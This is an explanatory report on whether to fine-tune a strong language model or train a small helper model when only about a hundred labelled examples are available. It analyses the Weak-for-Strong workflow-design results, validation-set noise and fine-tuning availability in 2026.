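# Fine-tuning a strong language model on a small dataset or training a separate weak model

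## What are the two options, and who can use them?

A language model is a program that predicts text, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during its training. Someone who has only a small set of labelled examples (inputs paired with correct answers) and wants a capable language model, called the strong model, to do better on a task has two options. The first is fine-tuning, which means training the strong model further on the examples, changing some or all of its weights. The second is to use the examples to train a smaller, cheaper model, called the weak model, that works alongside the strong model or replaces it. A strong model is frozen if its weights are left unchanged, and a weak model trained to work with a frozen strong model is called a helper.

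Suppose a hospital department has 100 referral letters, each marked "urgent", "soon" or "routine" by a consultant. When a strong model is given each letter and a description of the three categories, it agrees with the consultant on 70 of the 100. With direct fine-tuning, the department trains a copy of the strong model on the letters, and the copy sorts new letters by itself. With a helper, the department leaves the strong model unchanged and trains a small model to assist it, for example by reading each letter first and writing a note on what to look for. The department could also skip training and paste a few dozen of the marked letters into the strong model's prompt, so either kind of training is worth the trouble only if it does better than that.

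### How the training methods work

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers to given inputs. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For an input x whose correct answer consists of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the training software computes a loss:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

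This loss is the token-level cross-entropy, where θ stands for the weights and the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. If "urgent" is one token and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at a probability of 0.9, it falls to 0.11. The software calculates a small change to each weight that would lower the loss, makes the change and repeats the process, usually passing through the whole dataset several times. Microsoft advises customers of its cloud service to start with this method for most projects. However, the formula shows that the loss covers only the tokens of the answer. The consultant wrote one word per letter, so the model has no examples of the consultant's reasoning to imitate.

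Changing every weight of a strong model takes a lot of computer memory, and most small projects use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to avoid it. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W0 alone and learns a small addition to it:

W = W0 + BA

Suppose W0 has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers. B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns, where r (the rank) is a small number the user picks. At r = 8, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the original. According to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, LoRA costs less and needs less training data, while full fine-tuning can reach higher quality. Choosing the rank involves the same trade-off, since a higher rank lets LoRA represent a wider range of changes to W0 but also makes it easier to memorise 100 letters.

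In reinforcement learning, the model trains on scores for its own outputs rather than on answers to copy. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes a typical loop. The model generates several responses to a prompt, a reward function written by the user scores each one, and the service updates the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. For the referral letters, the reward could be 1 when the model's category matches the consultant's and 0 otherwise. If the model writes out its reasoning before naming a category, training strengthens whatever reasoning tended to lead to the consultant's category, without anyone having to write example reasoning. With 16 responses per letter, each pass yields 1,600 scored responses, but they still come from only 100 letters. If all 16 responses to a letter earn the same score, a method that compares responses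 with one another learns nothing from that letter.

In-context learning doesn't change the model's weights. The user puts examples in the prompt, and the model picks up the pattern from them. The effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt, so the user pays to process them on every call, though providers discount repeated text.

### What a separate weak model can do

A weak model can act as an adviser, which reads the input and writes guidance for the strong model, as in the hospital case. It can also act as a workflow designer. A workflow is a program that calls a model one or more times and combines the results into an answer. For the letters, it might have the strong model list the symptoms, compare them with the referral criteria, and vote over five attempts. Researchers have trained a model with 7 billion parameters (weights) to write such programs. Advisers and designers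 only need to be able to send text to the strong model and get text back.

A decoding-time adjuster changes the strong model's token probabilities as it generates text. The department would fine-tune a small model on the letters and keep an untouched copy. At every token, it would measure how far the training moved the small model's probabilities and apply the same shift to the strong model's before picking the token. This imitates fine-tuning the strong model without changing its weights. Both models must share a token vocabulary, and the department would need the strong model's probabilities at each step, so it couldn't use this method with a service that returns only finished text.

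The weak model can serve as a checker, or verifier. The strong model proposes several answers, the weak model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. A checker cannot help when every proposed answer is wrong, and it is more useful when answers are long and varied than when there are three categories to choose from.

The weak model can also serve as a labeller. The department trains it on the 100 letters, has it mark 10,000 others that no consultant has read, and trains the strong model on those 10,000 marked letters. The small model's marks are weak labels, which are cheaper but less reliable than the consultant's marks, known as trusted labels because they are known to be accurate. This arrangement belongs partly to each option, because it trains a separate weak model but does not keep the strong model frozen.

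Finally, the weak model can replace the strong one and answer alone. Microsoft gives the example of CoStar Group, a property company that fine-tuned Ministral-3B, a model of about 3 billion parameters, for home search on Homes.com. CoStar wanted low cost and fast responses at high volume, and a frontier model would have been slower and more expensive. Microsoft is describing its own customer and gives no accuracy figures, but CoStar's reasons are common, and a weak model is often cheaper to use even when its answers are worse.

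### How to divide 100 examples

Developers usually divide labelled data into three parts. They use the training set to change the model's weights, the validation set to choose the prompt, rank, number of passes and method, and the test set to measure the final result. That measurement is reliable only if they haven't used the test examples for anything else. A 60/20/20 split of the department's 100 letters leaves 60 for training. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples, so the department is at the bottom of that range before the split and well below it afterwards.

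The 20 validation letters also give only a rough estimate of accuracy. A method that is right 70% of the time in the long run has a standard error of about 10 percentage points on 20 letters, and could score 50% or 90% by luck. Choosing the best of many candidates makes the estimate too high. If the department tries ten prompts that are all 70% accurate, and their errors are independent, the best score will be about 85% on average. In practice, different prompts fail on the same letters, which reduces the overestimate somewhat. The department can get a better estimate with cross-validation, in which it trains on 80 letters, measures on the other 20, and rotates until every letter has been used for measurement. This takes five training runs instead of one. Making fewer choices also reduces the number of labels needed. Google Cloud treats the validation set as optional and recommends leaving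 the training settings at their defaults for a first attempt.

Often there is no training set, because expert labels are slow and expensive to collect. Many benchmarks come with a test set and at best a small validation set, because their makers meant to measure models rather than train them. A few dozen or a few hundred validation examples are then the only labelled data that anyone may use before the test, so they have to be used both for training and for choosing between models. Comparisons between the two options therefore depend a good deal on whether and how each one used the validation set.

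### Who can fine-tune a strong model in December 2026

Anyone can put examples in a prompt, but changing a strong model's weights requires permission from whoever holds them. That permission became harder to get during 2026.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job have been unable to start one. On 2 July, OpenAI also barred organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days from starting new jobs. The remaining customers will lose that access on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. The models that customers can still fine-tune are old. One developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* counted only the GPT-4.1 family for supervised fine-tuning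 and o4-mini for reinforcement learning. All of these date from April 2025, and OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and the smallest GPT-4.1 model, along with their fine-tuned versions, for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

Fine-tuning has become even less available for Anthropic's Claude models. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service, as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude, and it offered Anthropic's smallest model of the time. In July 2026, Claude 3 Haiku was still the only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, and only one data-centre region, us-west-2, supported the training. But AWS accepts no new fine-tuning jobs on a model once it has "Legacy" status, and AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives Claude 3 Haiku that status in us-west-2 from 10 March and ends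 its service there from 10 September. The list was therefore out of date for Claude, and there no longer seems to be a public way to fine-tune a Claude model. Meta's Llama models on the same list are closed to fine-tuning too, because AWS retired the 3.2 versions in July and moved the 3.1 and 3.3 versions to Legacy on 30 September. Among the text models on the list, only Amazon's own Nova family can still be fine-tuned.

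Microsoft's Foundry service still lets existing fine-tuning customers train OpenAI models that OpenAI itself is abandoning. By June Microsoft had extended their training on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini to at least April 2027. It did so because of heavy use: davevoutila (2026) wrote on Microsoft's blog, in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, that hundreds of customers had pushed trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of those two models. For everyone else, training on each model ends when the base model retires, and the June schedule put all those retirements in October 2026. The one newer exception is GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and leaves Foundry in February 2027. In May Microsoft announced reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 at "gated" general availability, meaning that customers need approval.

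Unlike the other large developers, Google has been adding models that customers can fine-tune. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list supervised fine-tuning as generally available for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite from 19 October 2026, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash from 20 November. Google also offers reinforcement learning for 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite. These models are recent, but they are among Google's faster and cheaper ones. Google released four Gemini 4 models in October and November, three of which it calls frontier models, and did not announce fine-tuning for any of them. For Gemini 3 and later models, Google Cloud charges one and a half times the base price for using a tuned model.

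Open-weight models are those whose developers publish the weights for download, so using them doesn't require anyone's continuing permission. It does require hardware, which several companies now rent out through services that handle most of the engineering. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes one such service, Tinker. The customer keeps the data and writes the training loop, which calls four functions on Tinker's machines: generate tokens, compute the gradients (the direction in which each weight should move), update the weights, and save the state. These functions support both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The available models range from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters and include Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS.

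Thinking Machines Lab also reports that business customers have trained models on Tinker that beat frontier models at the customers' own tasks. The company sells the service and picked the cases, so they are evidence that this can happen but little evidence of how often it does, especially with 100 examples. According to the same post, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 42.9% on a test of tool use before fine-tuning, 63.2% after supervised fine-tuning, and 70.6% after self-distillation fine-tuning, in which expert demonstrations guide the model's learning from its own responses. A single score for "fine-tuning" in a comparison may therefore come from the weaker method.

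If the best closed models are better at the task than open ones, an outsider who fine-tunes an open model has to close that gap before gaining any advantage. Fine-tuning may well close it on a narrow task, but the largest open models are expensive to train and run, even with LoRA.

Apart from private deals, most outsiders can use the strongest models only as they are, without fine-tuning them. For the hospital department, the choice in December 2026 is between fine-tuning something like Gemini 3.8 Flash and using a Gemini 4 or a current Claude unchanged, with better prompts or a helper. An experiment that compares a fine-tuned model with the same model plus a helper answers a slightly different question, because in practice the alternative to fine-tuning is often a stronger model. When a provider retires a base model, the department also loses its fine-tuned copy and has to train again on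 whatever is then available. A helper that works only with text, such as an adviser or checker, can be used with the next strong model the same day, although that model may make different mistakes from the ones the helper learned to correct.

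## What happened when a trained 7B model was tested against a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini?

In *Weak-for-Strong*, Nie, Feng and colleagues (2025) used the same small sets of labelled examples to test both options. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024, and separately trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write workflows for an unmodified GPT-4o-mini. The workflows scored higher than the fine-tuned model on all seven tasks, by 12 points on average. Nie and colleagues concluded that, with limited data, training a weak model works better than fine-tuning the strong one directly. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but much of it has little to do with how each method used its labels.

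### How the weak model designs a workflow

The weak model is Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model built for programming. Its prompt contains a task description, an example workflow, and a list of functions that a workflow may use. These functions call GPT-4o-mini, run Python code, extract an answer from a long reply and, for programming tasks, try a solution on the problem's public tests.

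The weak model (from here on, the designer) first writes an analysis of what to improve, then a complete Python function that must take a question and return an answer. The designer chooses everything else about the function, including the wording of the prompts and the number of calls to GPT-4o-mini. Earlier systems of this kind usually assembled workflows from a fixed set of parts, such as a revision step or a voting step.

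The software first runs the new function on a single validation example to catch bugs. If the function crashes, the designer gets the error message and up to three attempts to fix it. GPT-4o-mini then answers the validation set using the new workflow. Nie and colleagues randomly split that set into a private part, used to compute an accuracy score, and a public part, used to collect wrong answers alongside the correct ones. The score and the errors go into the designer's prompt for the next round, and each task gets ten rounds. After every second round, the software clears the history except for the original instructions and the latest workflow with its feedback.

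In the referral letter example, the designer's feedback after one round might show that its workflow agreed with the consultant 70% of the time, and include three letters that GPT-4o-mini had marked "soon" and the consultant "urgent". The next workflow could have GPT-4o-mini list warning signs before choosing a category.

Any model that can write Python can run this loop without training. To train the designer, Nie and colleagues had it write five candidate workflows per round, scored all five, and carried the best one forward. Each workflow earned a reward of 1 if its accuracy beat every earlier round, 0.5 if it beat only the round before, and 0 otherwise. They collected this data in advance because running workflows during training would have been slow and expensive. They then discarded workflows with extremely poor scores, which left 212 trajectories of one or two rounds each from five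 tasks.

The training method is reward-weighted regression. It is supervised fine-tuning on the designer's own output, with more weight on the attempts that earned more reward:

maximise Σₜ exp(rₜ/τ) · log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is everything in the designer's prompt at round t, aₜ is the analysis and workflow the designer wrote, π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability it assigns to that text, rₜ is the reward, and τ is a constant that Nie and colleagues set to 0.4. A reward of 1 gives a weight of exp(2.5), or about 12.2, a reward of 0.5 gives about 3.5, and a reward of 0 gives 1. The designer therefore learns to imitate all of its attempts, but a workflow that set a new record counts about twelve times as much as one that failed.

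The April 2025 preprint has a plus sign in this formula where the multiplication should be, which is almost certainly a misprint. The reward term doesn't contain θ, so adding it would have no effect on the weights, and the method would be ordinary supervised fine-tuning on good and bad attempts alike. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019), which builds on the same method, multiplies the two terms. Nie and colleagues also trained another copy of the designer on the same data with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and it did much worse, which suggests that their own method multiplied the terms.

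Training took half an hour on two Nvidia H100s, or one GPU-hour. Collecting the trajectories cost 10 to 20 dollars per dataset in calls to GPT-4o-mini.

### The scores on seven tasks

The designer trained on the first five tasks in the table below, but not on GPQA or HumanEval. It still ran its ten rounds on the validation examples of those two tasks before the test. The scores are averages over three runs and show the percentage of correct answers, except on DROP, which gives partial credit to an answer that shares some words with the correct one.

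| Task | Validation examples | Test examples | Prompt with 5 examples | Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | Untrained designer | Trained designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 128 | 800 | 80.9 | 75.9 | 85.3 | 87.5 |
| MMLU Pro (exam questions with up to ten options) | 128 | 800 | 60.8 | 61.1 | 61.0 | 64.8 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 86 | 341 | 69.5 | 76.2 | 86.0 | 86.8 |
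| GSM Hard (word problems with large numbers) | 128 | 800 | 43.0 | 41.2 | 60.6 | 76.6 |
| MATH (hard competition problems) | 119 | 486 | 57.1 | 56.8 | 58.6 | 63.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 60 | 138 | 37.4 | 41.8 | 39.8 | 45.9 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 33 | 131 | 87.8 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 95.4 |
| Average | | | 62.4 | 62.3 | 69.1 | 74.3 |

On average, fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on the whole validation set did no better than putting five examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning was ahead on three of the seven tasks, but by only 0.3 points on one of them, MMLU Pro. It was clearly behind on DROP, by 5 points over 800 questions. Fine-tuning did improve on using no examples on MMLU Pro, where GPT-4o-mini scored 56.1 without them and gained about 5 points with either method.

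The most informative result is the untrained designer's average of 69.1, which is 6.9 points above the fine-tuned model's. Training the designer adds another 5.1 points, so more than half of the 12-point lead was there before the 7B model was trained. Those 6.9 points come from letting a programming model write and revise workflows with feedback from the validation set. They don't show whether labelled examples are better used to train a weak model or a strong one, because neither was trained to produce the 69.1 average.

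The remaining 5.1 points come from training, although GSM Hard contributes an outsized share. The trained designer gained 16 points on that task and an average of 3.3 on the other six. It also improved on the two tasks outside its training data, by 6.1 points on GPQA and 2.7 on HumanEval, so it had learned something general about writing workflows. The GPQA figure is imprecise because it rests on 138 questions. The reward weighting seems to have been essential. The copy that Nie and colleagues trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning averaged 67.7, slightly below the untrained designer, mainly because its MBPP score fell from 86.0 to 72.4.

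The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini had only supervised fine-tuning. When both sides use supervised fine-tuning, the designer leads by 5.4 points. Nie and colleagues didn't try reinforcement learning on the strong model, and OpenAI has only offered that to outsiders for a few of its reasoning models.

### What the workflows do that a single call cannot

The fine-tuned model had to answer each question by itself, while the workflows called an unchanged GPT-4o-mini many times and often also ran code. Nie and colleagues print several of the trained designer's workflows, so readers can see how they gained points.

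For GSM Hard, the workflow has GPT-4o-mini write five Python programs that solve the problem, runs them all, and returns the most common result. GSM Hard consists of school word problems with the numbers replaced by much larger ones, so a model that does the arithmetic in text often makes mistakes, while Python does not. The trained designer beats the fine-tuned model by 35.4 points on this task, which is 42% of its total lead across all seven tasks. Nie and colleagues also gave a workflow designed for GPT-4o-mini to two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 55.0 and 53.8 on GSM Hard without it. With the workflow they scored 77.6 and 78.2, barely above GPT-4o-mini's 76.6, so the strength of the model that writes the program hardly matters on these problems once Python does the arithmetic.

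For MBPP, the workflow generates three candidate programs, runs each on the problem's public tests, and can revise them based on the results. It returns a program that passes, if any does. A fine-tuned model that writes only one program can't use test results to choose or revise its answer. Running code is most useful on MBPP, HumanEval and GSM Hard, which together account for 70% of the designer's total lead. On the other four tasks, the lead averages 6.4 points.

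The MMLU Pro workflow relies on generating many answers. It has GPT-4o-mini play three kinds of expert, collects five answers from each, has the model revise all fifteen in light of the others, and takes a vote. For most questions it generates 30 answers, compared with one from the fine-tuned model, and it scores 3.7 points higher. A hospital department sorting letters into three categories has no code to run or tests to pass, so its result would probably be closer to this one than to the one on GSM Hard.

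Voting alone explains only a small part of the lead. The self-consistency baseline has the model write out its reasoning five times and takes the most common answer. It averages 64.2, compared with 61.3 when the model writes out its reasoning once. If voting helped the fine-tuned model by the same amount, that model would reach about 65, still 9 points behind the trained designer.

However, the designer's workflow for MATH is self-consistency. It asks for five solutions and returns the most common answer. It scored 63.0, while the version that Nie and colleagues used as a baseline scored 58.1. The gap must come from the wording of the prompt, how the program extracts the final answer, or luck. Something similar happened on DROP, where the workflow takes five answers and asks GPT-4o-mini to pick the most frequent. Its prompt includes instructions such as writing "3" instead of "three", which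 matter because the scoring compares words. The designer could have learned this from the error cases. That is useful to learn from a hundred examples, but fine-tuning normally teaches this kind of thing well too.

The workflows also worked well when moved between tasks, which further suggests that they are fairly generic. Nie and colleagues trained the designer on MBPP alone and used the resulting workflow unchanged on HumanEval. It scored 96.4, compared with 95.4 for the workflow the designer had developed on HumanEval's own validation problems. A workflow from MMLU Pro scored 44.4 on GPQA, compared with 45.9 for one made for GPQA. Labelled examples from the target task apparently made little difference. Someone with very few labels could therefore borrow a workflow from a similar task, but this result weakens the claim that the experiment compares two ways of using labels.

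The designer in the main table learned from the validation sets of five tasks, 589 examples in all, while the fine-tuned model presumably had only the 33 to 128 examples from the task it was tested on. This extra data could make the comparison unfair, but it was probably not decisive, since designers trained on a single task did about as well as the five-task designer where the two can be compared.

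Later work found that repeated attempts can account for the whole benefit of a better workflow. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that automatically rewrite a harness, a broader term for the program around a model, including its prompts, tools, memory and control flow. Each method had five attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that a model solves by typing commands into a computer. Averaged over three recent models, a single attempt with the original harness solved 68.2% of the tasks. Five independent attempts, with the model choosing among them, solved 72.3%, while five rounds of rewriting the harness solved 67.4%. When the methods could also see the results of the tasks' own tests, repeated attempts reached 82.0% and rewriting 69.7%. The paper found that rewriting did help in long games, improving on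 repeated attempts by 80% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3.

Those experiments don't refute *Weak-for-Strong*, because the model that did the rewriting was untrained and terminal tasks are quite unlike exam questions. But Nie and colleagues found the same weakness in ADAS, an older system that uses GPT-4o to design workflows. Thirty rounds of ADAS, each building on the last, did no better than thirty workflows written independently. They don't report the same check for their own designer. Generating ten independent workflows with the untrained 7B model and choosing the best on the validation set would show how much of the 69.1 comes from feedback and how much from having ten tries.

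### How good was the fine-tuning baseline?

The preprint describes the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini baseline only as supervised learning on the validation dataset. It refers to an appendix for details, but that appendix covers only the prompting and workflow baselines. The preprint doesn't give the number of passes over the data, the learning rate or, most importantly, what the model learned to write. It does give the designer's learning rate, number of passes, batch size and sampling temperature.

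The format of the training answers could matter a great deal. GSM Hard and MMLU Pro are usually scored on a number or a letter. If Nie and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini to produce only that, it may have learned to skip the reasoning it would otherwise have written, and its scores would understate what fine-tuning can do. The fine-tuned model probably still reasoned on MATH, where it scored 56.8 and the unchanged model, told to reason step by step, scored 56.9. A model of this size would almost certainly do far worse on hard competition problems without writing out any working. But MATH comes with written solutions to imitate, and most of the other datasets offer less. The 5-point loss on DROP, where many questions require counting or subtraction, could have occurred because the model learned to give a short answer immediately, or because it was trained for too many passes over 128 examples.

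Having only a hundred examples makes it hard to find good fine-tuning settings. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned on the validation set to give the baseline the same data as the workflows, which is the right principle. But if all the labels are used for training, none are left for choosing the learning rate or noticing that the model is getting worse. The designer has less of this problem because it uses the labels for feedback and can keep measuring accuracy with them.

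Nie and colleagues call the cost of training the designer negligible compared with that of fine-tuning a strong model. They don't report what it cost to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini, but a few passes over 128 short examples cannot have been expensive. They report that their designer cost 90 cents in total on HumanEval, 40 for the ten rounds and 50 for the test runs, compared with $20.90 for ADAS. A fairer comparison with fine-tuning would also count running costs, since a workflow that generates 30 answers to a question does so every time it is used.

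### Putting the fine-tuned model inside the workflow

Two things differ between the fine-tuned model and the trained designer's system. One has new weights and answers in a single call, and the other has the old weights and answers through a workflow. To separate the effects, an experimenter needs four systems:

| | Single call | Designed workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o-mini | 62.4 | 74.3 |
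| Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | not tested |

*Weak-for-Strong* lacks the experiment that would fill the empty cell, which is to run the fine-tuned model in the workflow. If that model scored 80, the best use of the examples would be to fine-tune the strong model and also train the weak one, and the headline comparison would be between two methods that work best together. A score of about 74 would mean that fine-tuning added nothing to the workflow. A score well below 74 would mean that fine-tuning had damaged abilities the workflow depends on, such as writing Python programs on request.

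Experiments on smaller models suggest that any of these can happen. *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (Soylu, Potts and Khattab, 2024) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three tasks, keeping the workflows fixed and improving the prompts, the weights, or both in turn. Improving the prompts meant running the workflow, keeping the runs that ended in a correct answer, and searching for those that worked best as examples in the prompt. Improving the weights meant LoRA training on the same kind of successful runs. Strategies that changed both worked best in seven of the nine combinations of model and task. On HotPotQA, which requires searching Wikipedia twice, Mistral-7B initially answered 17.2% of questions correctly. New weights alone raised this to 22.9%, new prompts alone to 33.8%, and improving the prompts, then the weights, then the prompts again to 37.6%. Two of the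 tasks had about 1,000 training examples, more than most people facing the choice in this report have. The third, classifying iris flowers, had 50, and its results were erratic. Changing both prompts and weights helped Mistral-7B but gave Llama-3-8B no advantage over changing prompts alone, and neither result is precise because the test set had only 50 flowers.

*WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match to the empty cell. It compared training the weights, searching for a better harness, and alternating between the two, with matched budgets. It tested Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters on question answering with a search tool, mathematics with Python, and chess puzzles. Alternating beat either method alone by 7.7 to 24.4 points. Which single method was better depended on the task. In question answering, harness search alone matched the best result of weight training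 with far fewer trial runs. In mathematics, harness search achieved almost nothing until the weights had been trained a little.

This is a good reason to doubt that an experiment with one side frozen can show which side should get the examples. But Kim and colleagues had 16,000 to 19,000 problems for weight training and 256 for harness search, so their study can't show what happens when there are only a hundred for both. They also report the best test score each method reached during its run, so luck raises every method's score a little. The mathematics test has only 60 problems, taken from two years of a competition, so luck could add several points there, though hardly 24.

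The order of the two steps also matters. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026), a search first adapted the harness to a weaker model on seven office-type tasks. Fine-tuning that model inside the adapted harness, on complete demonstrations from a stronger model, then lowered its scores on all seven tasks by 4 to 30 points. The same training had helped under the original harness. The paper attributes the drop to the weaker model adopting the stronger model's way of planning without the skill to carry it out, which made it a poor fit for a harness built around its old habits. Having the stronger model rewrite only the step where the weaker model went wrong avoided the drop.

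A proper test would therefore let the designer run its ten rounds on the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, not just put that model into a workflow developed for the original. The model calls would cost only 40 cents for a task like HumanEval. Later systems have divided the work in the same way as *Weak-for-Strong*. For instance, *Evo²* (2026) trains the model that designs the harness and leaves the one that does the task fixed.

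### How far can 33 validation problems be trusted?

Every step of the designer's loop depends on accuracy scores from small validation sets. The scores determine the rewards during training, and the best-scoring workflow is the natural one to keep at the end, so it matters how much of a score is due to luck.

If a workflow answers a fraction p of all possible problems correctly, its score on n randomly chosen problems has a standard error of

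SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the true accuracy. For a workflow that is right 90% of the time, tested on HumanEval's 33 validation problems, it is √(0.9 × 0.1/33), or 5.2 percentage points, so a score between 85% and 95% would be unsurprising. On 128 problems at 60% accuracy, it is 4.3 points. The standard errors in *Weak-for-Strong* are larger than these because it computes scores from only the private part of each validation set. If the private part is half, a HumanEval score uses 16 or 17 problems and has a standard error of about 7 points.

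Choosing the best of several workflows inflates the winner's score, just as it did with the hospital's ten prompts. If ten workflows are all exactly 90% accurate and the errors in their measured scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will be on average 1.54 standard errors too high. With a standard error of 5.2 points, the winner would score about 98%, or 8 points too high. An exact calculation gives about 97%, since no score can exceed 100%. The best score so far would still climb over the ten rounds, even though the workflows are all equally accurate.

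This can cause the worse workflow to be chosen by chance, though it doesn't inflate the scores in the seven-task table, which come from separate test problems. If one workflow is really 93% accurate and another 90%, and their errors are independent, the worse one will come out ahead on 33 problems roughly a third of the time.

As with the prompts, the overestimate is smaller in practice because all the workflows answer the same problems. A few very hard problems among the 33 would lower every workflow's score without changing the ranking, and problems that every workflow solves don't change it either. Only problems on which the workflows disagree can separate them. *Task-CoEvolve* (Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki, 2026) uses this to save money when searching for a harness, by testing new candidates mostly on tasks where earlier ones disagreed.

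The size of the benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between two workflows' successes and failures across problems. If every pair has the same ρ, the winner's expected overestimate shrinks to

1.54 × SE × √(1 − ρ)

If the workflows' mistakes are independent (ρ = 0), two workflows with 90% accuracy disagree on about six of the 33 problems. At a ρ of 0.75, they disagree on one or two, the overestimate halves to about 4 points, and the chance of preferring the 90% workflow to the 93% one drops to about one in five. Workflows that all call GPT-4o-mini with similar prompts are likely to share most of their failures, so the overestimate for *Weak-for-Strong* is probably closer to 4 points than to 8. But if the 33 problems happen to be easier than usual, all ten scores are too high, and comparing them with one another won't reveal it.

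The same arithmetic applies to the rewards. If two successive workflows are equally good and make independent mistakes, the later one scores higher nearly half the time and earns a reward for it. Real improvements could also go unrewarded. During training, the best of the designer's five candidates went forward, and on 128 problems the best of five equally good candidates scores about 5 points too high if their mistakes are independent. The next workflow had to beat that inflated score, so a real improvement of 3 points would often have earned nothing. Many of the 212 trajectories must have carried the wrong reward. The test scores show that training still worked, presumably because the errors in the rewards partly cancelled out and because some improvements, such as switching to Python on GSM Hard, were far larger than the noise.

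### Training, tuning and choosing with the same few labels

For the five tasks in its training data, the designer used the same validation examples to determine rewards during training, to get feedback during the ten rounds of design, and to identify the best workflow. This is legitimate because it doesn't use the test set, but it means the validation scores no longer measure quality. A workflow can do well on those 128 problems because the designer saw the errors on some of them and wrote instructions to address them. A designer can also learn habits that worked on those problems by luck.

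The fine-tuned model has the same problem, but worse, because it can memorise the examples. After a few passes, its accuracy on the training data may be close to 100% regardless of how well it handles new examples. Whoever trains it has to either hold back some labels, which leaves fewer to learn from, or choose the settings without knowing how well they work.

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, tested what happens when researchers have only a handful of examples both to teach a model a task and to choose the prompt and training settings. At the time, researchers often claimed that a model had learned a task from a handful of examples when they had used many more to make those choices. The study covered nine models, from 82 million to 175 billion parameters, and 41 types of factual question, such as where a person was born. Each type had five labelled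 examples and about a dozen prompts to choose from. The selection methods included cross-validation and minimum description length, which scores a prompt by how well the model predicts each example from the ones before it.

Both methods were only slightly better than picking a prompt at random. They closed between 20% and 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. With the largest model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. For most of the other models, the chosen prompt beat the average one in only about 56% of cases. In tests with the smaller models, using 40 examples instead of five brought no consistent improvement.

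Choosing the settings for fine-tuning was no easier. Perez and colleagues used ADAPET, a method for fine-tuning on very small datasets, with 32 examples per task and 16 combinations of two settings: when to stop training and how many words to mask. Averaged over eight tasks, the combination chosen by cross-validation scored 73.0, compared with 73.9 for a random combination and 77.2 for the best one. A preliminary analysis suggested that reliably choosing better-than-average settings would take several thousand examples. Current models may be less sensitive to the wording of a prompt than these older ones, but a better model doesn't remove the main difficulty, sampling error, which depends on the number of examples and the size of the differences between candidates.

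Perez and colleagues recommend counting every labelled example that influenced any decision about weights, prompts or settings, and comparing methods at the same total. By that standard, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini used 33 to 128 examples per task. The trained designer used 589 for training, plus 60 for feedback on GPQA and 33 for feedback on HumanEval. Any labels that Nie and colleagues used to choose ten rounds or a τ of 0.4, or to set up the fine-tuning, would also count.

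The hospital department has 100 letters, which is more than the 40 examples at which cross-validation barely worked but fewer than the thousands that would make it reliable. Testing on each letter once gives a standard error of about 4.6 points at 70% accuracy. That is small enough to distinguish a workflow with 85% accuracy from a prompt with 70%, a gain like the one on MBPP, but too large to choose between two workflows that differ by 3 points or to find the best of ten learning rates.

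## How few examples does it take to bring out what a strong model can already do?

In *Weak-for-Strong*, fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 33 to 128 examples did no better on average than putting five examples in its prompt. In other experiments, though, a single example doubled a model's score. The results are compatible because a small dataset can greatly improve a model that has an ability it isn't using, but does much less for one that lacks the ability or already uses it fully.

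### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it does so under some reasonable prompt, one that doesn't supply the capability itself. For translating single French words, a prompt may tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. Elicitation is training that makes a model exhibit a capability it already possesses, and teaching is training that adds one it lacked.

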